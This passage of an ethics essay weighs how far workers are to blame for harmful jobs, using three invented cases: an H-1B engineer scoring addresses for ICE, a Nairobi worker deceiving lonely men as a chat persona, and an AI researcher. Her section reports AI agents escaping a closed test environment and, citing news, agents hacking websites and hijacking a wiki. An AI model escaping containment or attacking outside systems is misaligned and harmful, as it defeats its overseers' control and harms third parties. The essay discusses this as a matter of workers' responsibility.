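If a team needs one person to question the chief executive at a staff meeting, it should be someone who could cope with being fired. Everyone who builds the product shares the problem, so it is unfair to leave the most dangerous part of solving it to whoever would lose most. A visa holder who keeps quiet while a citizen speaks isn't free-riding if they help in ways that suit their position. Abdalla similarly says that people on visas or with several dependents can contribute discreetly.

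Citizenship is only a rough guide to who should volunteer. Mohamed points out that many contractors at the big tech companies can't afford proper health care and don't get sick leave. A citizen in that position may have less to spare than a senior engineer who got a green card last year.

A worker who goes first must also ask the people they claim to protect. Jackson says that when Google fired 50 workers after sit-ins in 2024, many of them hadn't taken part directly. A citizen who stages a protest on a team full of visa holders may also put the visa holders' jobs at risk. And some visa holders, like Mohamed, would rather speak for themselves.

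The worker still has her own duty to refuse. If every citizen on the team stays silent, they have failed her, and she can say so, but she is still responsible to the journalists for the code she wrote.

### Time, conscience clauses and money

Governments and employers could make it much easier for workers to refuse. The simplest change would be to give people longer to find a sponsor, as Australia does, but the United States is considering abolishing its grace period. DHS argues that this would save work, because officials may have had to consider the grace period in more than 1.9 million petitions and applications since late 2017. Shen replies that DHS hasn't said how many of these needed more than a first look, or how much time abolition would save.

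Before the grace period began in 2017, a worker who missed the deadline had to ask for discretion by showing "extraordinary circumstances", according to another LexisNexis (2022) commentary. Refusing to help spy on journalists might qualify, but few people would want to risk their family's future on that.

DHS reasonably points out that a work visa exists for work, and a longer grace period would let some people stay for months without the job that justified their admission. But with 180 days and permission to work in the meantime, the engineer would lose the excuse of a short deadline and could fairly be expected to refuse. A state that keeps the deadline short is partly to blame if she doesn't.

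A conscience clause gives workers a legal right to refuse certain tasks. Since the 1970s, American law has let many health workers decline to take part in abortions. A clause for engineers could cover a short list of work, such as tools for tracking people because of what they publish, and require the employer to offer another assignment where it has one. Agreeing on the list would be the hard part. The clause would also have to preserve a visa holder's status while a tribunal heard the dispute, because the case could take a year and the worker might have only 60 days before that status ran out.

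Without waiting for a law, employers can tell staff who the customers are, promise not to punish requests for reassignment, and keep objectors on the payroll while they look for another sponsor.

Colleagues can help with money, since few families could pay for a legal defence as Tyler Shultz's parents did. The Signals Network's *Tech Whistleblowing Guides* direct workers to support organisations, and *The Tech Worker Handbook*, listed by the Whistleblowing International Network, covers everyone from senior engineers to custodians. A fund could also pay living costs. If 90 colleagues gave $580 each, the $52,200 would cover the engineer's family expenses and health insurance for six months, but she would still have only 60 days to find a sponsor.

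### After the work is done

A worker who has left, or has stopped doing the harmful work, owes some honesty about what happened. Saying "I was afraid for my family, and I also liked the money" helps the next recruit more than claiming to have had no choice. Thirteen former Palantir employees were candid in this way when they said publicly that the company had betrayed the principles they joined for. Anyone who has signed a non-disparagement agreement, or may have broken the law, should see a lawyer before speaking, but can usually still be honest with themselves and their family.

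Candour may also help the victims directly. The engineer knows how the spyware gets into a phone and what traces it leaves. Sharing that through a lawyer with people who protect journalists could do more good than an apology.

Abdalla connects this kind of repair with *tawba*, the Islamic idea of repentance, which asks a person to feel remorse, stop doing the wrong and make amends for the harm. How much someone owes should depend on their part in the harm and on what they can afford. Michael Geoffrey Asia, who earned five cents a message, hardly owes his users a refund, and his campaigning for other data workers seems a generous form of repair. An engineer who made a fortune from shares in a surveillance company owes much more, and an apology would sound thin if they were still profiting from those shares.

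Some people who did nothing blameworthy still feel regret about what they did. Bernard Williams, who invented George the chemist, described this feeling in his 1976 paper "Moral Luck" and called it agent-regret. In his example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. He will feel differently from any bystander, even a passenger in the cab, because he was the one who did it. We would try to comfort him by telling him it wasn't his fault, but we would think a little less of him if he accepted this too quickly.

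Even if the driver did nothing wrong, feeling worse than the passenger does needn't be a mistake, because agent-regret needn't be a belief that one is guilty. It can make the driver want to do something for the child's family that nobody could demand of him, and the family might be hurt if he behaved like a stranger.

A maintainer who ran the login service for years without any way of knowing about the ministry is in much the same position as the driver. A captive in a scam compound who cheated a pensioner to avoid a beating is nearly in that position too, though the captive did it on purpose. Both may sensibly feel agent-regret, and neither needs to feel guilty. Agent-regret alone isn't enough for the engineer, who also has reason to feel guilty because she knew what her code was for and had at most a partial excuse.

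A worker's guilt can become another way of putting herself first. If she writes to ask forgiveness from a journalist who went to prison, she gives him one more thing to deal with. She could instead tell him what the software took from his phone and when, offer to testify, and let him decide whether to reply.

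## Three cases judged from start to finish

The three workers are invented, though many details come from real events. Meera is an H-1B engineer who works on a system for finding people to deport. Otieno is a contractor in Nairobi who poses as a romantic partner in online chats. Ruth is a researcher at a leading AI company who would lose $2.4 million in shares if she left. The cases are set in December 2026, and all three workers say they would lose too much by stopping.

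### Meera, who scores addresses

Meera came from India ten years ago and lives in Virginia with her eight-year-old daughter, a US citizen. Her employer hired her to write scheduling software for hospitals, but in February 2026 it moved her to a product it sells to ICE. Her code compares addresses from several government databases and scores how likely each one is to be a person's current home.

In March she asked to return to hospital work, and her manager refused. Since then she has applied for nine jobs and had no offers. In June she spent two weekends making the score more accurate, without being asked, because a wrong address sends armed agents to a stranger's door.

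Her product resembles ELITE, a tool that Palantir developed for ICE. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) reports that internal ICE material describes a tool that maps possible targets, compiles a dossier on each and gives their address a confidence score. DHS describes it more modestly, as software that produces "normalized address data". But reporting and officers' sworn testimony indicate that ICE also uses it to pick out "target rich" areas. If agents use Meera's score in the same way, there are very few steps between her code and an arrest.

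She can't easily blame the agency's data for what happens. LAist's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that health officials wrongly gave ICE records of millions of people, including some in the country legally, and that ICE passed them to Palantir. Palantir replied that its customers control their own data and that the dataset had since been purged. Loftus (2026) found in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that ICE also let new hires see restricted information in ELITE before they had passed background checks. An engineer who builds such a tool has good reason to expect misuse, so the work looks wrong even to someone who accepts deportation in principle, though a court has allowed ICE to use some of this data.

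Meera's justification is that a replacement would care less about mistakes. That may be true, but a more accurate score also leads agents to the right address more often. One former Palantir employee, quoted by Futurism, had a similar hope about the company and lost it: "Now we're not preventing them. We seem to be enabling them."

The government has already approved her immigrant petition, so she would keep her place in the green-card queue if she changed sponsors. She estimates a 40% chance of being fired if she refuses outright, and a 50% chance of then not finding a new sponsor in time. Together these give a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) that her daughter has to leave the only country she knows. They have enough savings to live in India for a year, so they wouldn't be destitute.

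She seems to have acted out of need. The transfer brought no raise, and she asked to leave the project before anyone had criticised her. The two weekends in June are harder to interpret, since Kurt Prüfer also improved his ovens in his free time. It would help to know whether she worked only on false matches or on finding more people.

On Brink and Nelkin's view, she has a partial excuse because her opportunity to refuse was poor in February and somewhat better by December. One application a month is not many for someone who thinks she is helping to break up families. Kelly would excuse her more, and Sliwa would excuse her very little after ten months of careful engineering. The most reasonable verdict is that she has a moderate partial excuse, which is weakening with time.

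She should therefore apply every week instead of every month. She should also decline new features, such as a map of whole neighbourhoods, even if she can't yet stop maintaining the score. Declining one feature is less likely to get her fired than quitting the project, and it keeps her from making the system more dangerous while she looks.

### Otieno, who writes as Anna

Otieno is 29. He trained as a teacher but never found a post. For fourteen months he has written to men as "Anna", a florist in Oregon. The job advertisement didn't mention deception, and he had signed a non-disclosure agreement before he found out about it. He earns $0.05 a message and sends about 150 a day, which comes to $7.50 a day or $195 a month. Each month his partner earns $80 and the family needs $230. They are two months behind on the rent.

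In September a 71-year-old widower told "Anna" that he had stopped buying his heart medicine so that he could afford more messages.

Connecting Otieno to this wrong requires no theory of complicity, because he tells the lies himself. But he is unusually easy to replace. Asia (2025), in *The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor*, describes several workers running one persona on different shifts, each reading the earlier chats so that the user wouldn't notice the change. If Otieno quits tonight, another worker will write to the widower as "Anna" tomorrow. Quitting would therefore hardly help the widower, though that doesn't justify the work.

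Otieno also says that lonely men enjoy the companionship, and some surely do. A company could offer them the same comfort honestly by telling them that they were paying to write to an actor. This company doesn't tell them because many would presumably stop paying.

Otieno's excuse depends on whether he could have lived on harmless work. Data labelling is common in Nairobi. A 404 Media reporter on the way to interview a labeller found that the driver did it too. Suppose that Otieno applied to three labelling companies and one offered him $110 a month. With his partner's wage, the family would have $190, $40 less than it needs, so he turned the offer down. He still sends out applications. His motive is plainly need. Staying in his job also hurts him, as it hurt one of Asia's colleagues, whose partner left and took their two-year-old son.

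Otieno's hardship is long and unrelieved, and it helped cause the deception, so he has a strong partial excuse under Coppola's proposal. He has almost none under Sliwa's theory, because he has written thousands of lies with a clear head. As with the spyware engineer, it seems wrong to hold his calm against him.

The widower's medicine changes what Otieno owes, but he doesn't have to resign. He can't refuse the chat, but as "Anna" he can tell the man to buy his medicine first, and he can reply more slowly and be duller company. He might get a warning or lose some shifts for this. If he keeps the man talking for another $0.05, his poverty excuses very little. He should also keep looking for work that pays $150 a month, which would let the family manage without "Anna". He owes no refunds, but after he leaves he could tell a reporter or a workers' association how the company treats users who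 say they are in trouble.

### Ruth, whose shares haven't vested

Ruth is 33, a US citizen with no dependents. She earns $420,000 a year training AI agents to work for longer without human help. She owns $1 million in shares and will receive another $2.4 million in shares over the next three years if she stays. A university has offered her a job at $170,000 a year.

In September a colleague's test showed agents from Ruth's team getting out of a closed test environment. The company released the agents two weeks later. Ruth was uneasy, mentioned it at lunch, and went back to work.

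The invented pay is plausible. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) reports that average for about 4,000 employees in 2025, with salaries for many roles starting above $200,000.

Ruth's contribution is real but hard to measure. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the example of a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm and contributes to later harms without necessarily deserving blame for them. Ruth's involvement in what people do with her agents is similarly indirect, but she is much more directly involved in what the agents do by themselves. Unlike in the other two cases, people disagree about whether her work is wrong at all.

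### The dispute about Ruth's work

Critics of companies like Ruth's can now cite actual incidents as well as forecasts. Beatrice Nolan reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Fortune, 2026) that OpenAI had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to "misaligned agent activity". Its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and targeted the Australian government for a second time. They also hijacked a German wiki, and OpenAI reportedly knew about the hijacking for months before independent researchers revealed it.

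Insiders had complained earlier about how the company was run. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, said in 2024 that its staff were "recklessly racing to be the first there". In a 2025 court filing by twelve former employees, reported by Fortune (2025), one of them declared that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had lied directly to staff. His claim needs some caution because he made it in a lawsuit and worked for a competitor. The evidence about the hacked websites doesn't depend on anyone's testimony.

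The argument is that if stronger agents could do far worse than this, the companies are exposing billions of people to a danger they never agreed to, partly to get rich. Even a small chance of catastrophe would then outweigh a great deal of convenience.

Defenders first point to AI's benefits. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has described a world with such "enormous total wealth" that companies might keep paying people whose work no longer has economic value. In the same period, he warned that wealth could become concentrated enough to "break society", so both sides can cite him. Defenders also argue that AI will be built anyway, and that it is safer if careful people build it first and learn how it fails.

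There is some evidence for that. OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face attack for six days, and the researcher Tomek Korbak says he was the company's technical contact for METR. Outsiders can't examine such a system well without someone like him inside. Anthropic has said it will let outside evaluators verify its safety practices. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) suggests that pressure from employees can also work. But OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers within months of the attack, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The firings show that an insider's influence can end suddenly, though they don't prove that the company punishes dissent, because it isn't clear what the researchers shared.

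Some of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in July, says AI won't soon improve itself because models lack the "research taste" to choose good experiments (Roytburg, 2026, *‘I’m just stuck’*). If he is right, there is more time to fix what is going wrong. But he also says most of his peers think self-improving AI is close, and it would be odd for Ruth to share their optimism about the technology and then rely on his doubts when she judges the danger.

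### What a judge can settle anyway

We can judge much of what Ruth did without deciding between the critics and the defenders. Both sides agree that a company that sees its agents escape from a test should find out why before releasing them. Ruth knew about the test, and her team made the agents, but she said nothing to anyone who could have delayed the release. Her silence was wrong whether or not AI turns out well, and it is the fault to press her on.

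Her case depends more on what she had reason to believe when she took the job and each time she decided to stay. If she has read the critics, asked to see the safety results and concluded that her team does more good than harm, she may be mistaken but not callous. If she has avoided the subject, she resembles the fertility doctor who never checked whether the treatment worked. She can also ask herself whether she would find the defenders as convincing if she earned $170,000.

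80,000 Hours gives a reason for caution when people can't settle an ethical question. It cites a survey of 931 philosophers in which only 23.6% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only results matter. Someone who takes a harmful job because its total benefits look larger is therefore relying on a minority view as well as on their own estimates. It is safer to choose a job that few moral views condemn if it does nearly as much good, and Ruth has such a job available.

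But caution can also be a reason to stay. A researcher who tests agents for dangerous behaviour might do harm by leaving if nobody as careful would replace her. That argument is much weaker for Ruth, whose job is to make the agents more capable.

### OpenAI's exit terms in 2024

If Ruth left, she would keep the $1 million that has vested. The unvested shares she would give up are pay for work she hasn't done yet, so she is wrong to say that leaving would cost her everything she has earned.

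For people leaving OpenAI in early 2024, the same statement could have been nearly true. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Kelsey Piper's reporting for Vox, which exposed the terms. The exit agreement forbade former staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or to admit that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing vested shares, which could be worth millions. In two cases Piper reviewed, the employees had seven days to decide. When one man refused and hired a lawyer, the company stopped saying it could cancel his shares and said it could prevent him from selling them.

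Most people signed. Kokotajlo didn't, and he estimated that the shares he expected to lose came to about 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. He also said he hadn't known about the provision, but documents leaked to Vox suggested that he and other executives had signed the terms, according to Gizmodo. On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested shares, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that it also released most of them from the ban on criticism, except where the ban bound both sides, and removed the ban from its exit papers.

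In December 2025 OpenAI went further and stopped making new staff wait six months for their first shares to vest. According to *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025), the aim was to let them take risks without fearing dismissal before they had received any shares. Ho left after eight months with about $700,000 in shares and told the press the next day that companies like OpenAI were overvalued. He can't sell until some time after the company lists on the stock market, so he still has a financial stake in its success. He was also criticising its price, not its safety. His case shows that leavers can now speak more freely than in 2024, but it is weaker evidence about someone who wants to reveal a dangerous test.

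If Ruth takes the university job, she loses $2.4 million in shares and $250,000 a year in salary, or $3.15 million over three years. Otieno would need more than 1,300 years to earn that. Ruth would still be a millionaire with a good job.

Her motive is therefore advancement, perhaps mixed with a sincere belief in the work. Brink and Nelkin would not accept pressure as an excuse, because every day she has had a fair opportunity to leave. Kelly wouldn't either, since living on a professor's salary is no great burden. Ruth has a better chance of being excused under Sliwa's theory than Otieno did, because Sliwa counts ignorance as an excuse. If Ruth meant to make people safer and had reasonable evidence that her work would do so, any wrong she did came from a mistake of fact. That is harder to claim after the September test.

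She is in a position to do more than the other two, and she has a greater duty to act. She should ask in writing why the company released the agents, and decide now what answer would make her resign. If the answer is bad, she can go to a regulator. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer quoted by Nolan, says California protects whistleblowers who report inside the company or to the government, but not those who go to private groups or the press. If she speaks publicly after leaving, she should disclose her $1 million in shares.

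### The three cases in numbers

Lepora and Goodin's formula, CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP), can help a judge compare the three cases, as long as nobody treats the results as measurements. All the inputs below are invented. Responsibility (RF) is the product of voluntariness, knowledge of the contribution, and knowledge that it was wrong, though Lepora and Goodin don't insist on multiplying them. Each of these three factors runs from 0 to 1, as do contribution (CF) and shared purpose (SP). Badness (BF) has no upper limit.

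Meera knows what her code does, has doubts about how wrong it is, and is under real pressure:

RF = 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.4

CB = (0.4 × 6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0) = 1.20

Otieno is under more pressure and has no doubts. The wrong counted here is the deception of the men he writes to himself, which is less bad than the deportation system, and his part in it is large:

RF = 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3

CB = (0.3 × 3 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0) = 0.72

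Ruth needs two calculations. If the critics are right, the wrong is enormous, her part is small, and she shares some of the company's wish to be first:

RF = 1 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.6

CB = (0.6 × 20 × 0.1) + (0.6 × 0.3) = 1.38

If the defenders are right, there is no wrong to contribute to. BF and SP are both zero, and so is the result.

On the critics' view, Ruth is the guiltiest, followed by Meera and then Otieno. The figures only rank the cases, and the ranking is easily changed. They don't show that Ruth is 15% guiltier than Meera, because the units have no fixed size. Each row below changes one input and keeps the critics' figures for Ruth.

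| What changes | Input | New result | New order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meera turned down a harmless sponsor | Voluntariness 0.5 → 0.9 | Meera 2.16 | Meera, Ruth, Otieno |
| Meera would be in danger in India | Voluntariness 0.5 → 0.2 | Meera 0.48 | Ruth, Otieno, Meera |
| The deportation system is half as bad | Badness 6 → 3 | Meera 0.60 | Ruth, Otieno, Meera |
| Otieno's users lose their savings | Badness 3 → 6 | Otieno 1.44 | Otieno, Ruth, Meera |
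| Ruth had good reason to trust the safety tests | Knowledge of wrongness 0.6 → 0.3 | Ruth 0.69 | Meera, Otieno, Ruth |

If Otieno began to enjoy draining the men's accounts, his shared purpose would rise from 0 to 1, but his result would rise only to 1.02 and he would still be last. Most people would judge him much more harshly than that.

The result can also depend on how the judge describes the wrong. If the wrong is the company's whole fraud and Otieno's contribution to it is 0.01, he scores 0.72 only if the whole fraud has a badness of 240, which is 80 times that of his own share. Few people would rate it that high. A judge who rated the whole fraud five times as bad as his share would get 0.3 × 15 × 0.01 = 0.045, and Otieno would look almost innocent because he has so many colleagues.

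The formula also leaves out the blame workers can share for one another's acts. In *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, Collins and de Haan distinguish how much a person is to blame from how many of the group's acts they are to blame for. That number grows when members share intentions and knowingly influence one another. Ruth's team has a common mission and argues about it daily, so she may have to answer for some of what her colleagues did. Otieno may have less to answer for in this way, because he has never met the other people who write as "Anna".

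A high score doesn't determine what Ruth should do, because the formula gives only *pro tanto* blame, which other considerations can outweigh. If staying really were the only way to make the agents safer, she could score 1.38 and still be right to stay.

### Where judges would still disagree

Two people can accept every fact about Meera and still disagree about how to judge her weekend work in June. One thinks the country may deport people who have no right to stay, so the wrong is mainly in the mistakes, and she spent her free time reducing them. The other thinks the raids themselves are wrong, and she spent her free time making them more effective. Their disagreement is about immigration enforcement, so knowing more about her visa wouldn't resolve it.

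Nearly everyone agrees that Otieno did wrong and was desperate. They disagree about whether an excuse has to show that something interfered with his judgment. Morse and Sliwa, for different reasons, think that pressure excuses little if the person is still thinking clearly. Coppola and Kelly think that having only terrible options is enough to excuse him. The widower's case suggests that a judge should lean towards the second view, but a judge who does must also be ready to excuse other calm people in terrible situations, including some the judge dislikes.

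People judging Ruth may disagree about whether a small contribution matters. If a rival would have released equally capable agents the same month, someone who requires a causal contribution for blame could consider hers close to zero. If the work is wrong, Lawson would still blame her for knowingly taking part.

They will disagree more about whether one careful company makes the race to build powerful AI safer or just faster. A judge who is unsure could multiply Ruth's result, 1.38, by the chance that the critics are right. At 40%, that gives 0.55, which puts her last. She passes Otieno at about 52% and Meera at about 87%. So someone who thinks the critics are probably right, but isn't close to certain, should judge Ruth more harshly than Otieno and less harshly than Meera.
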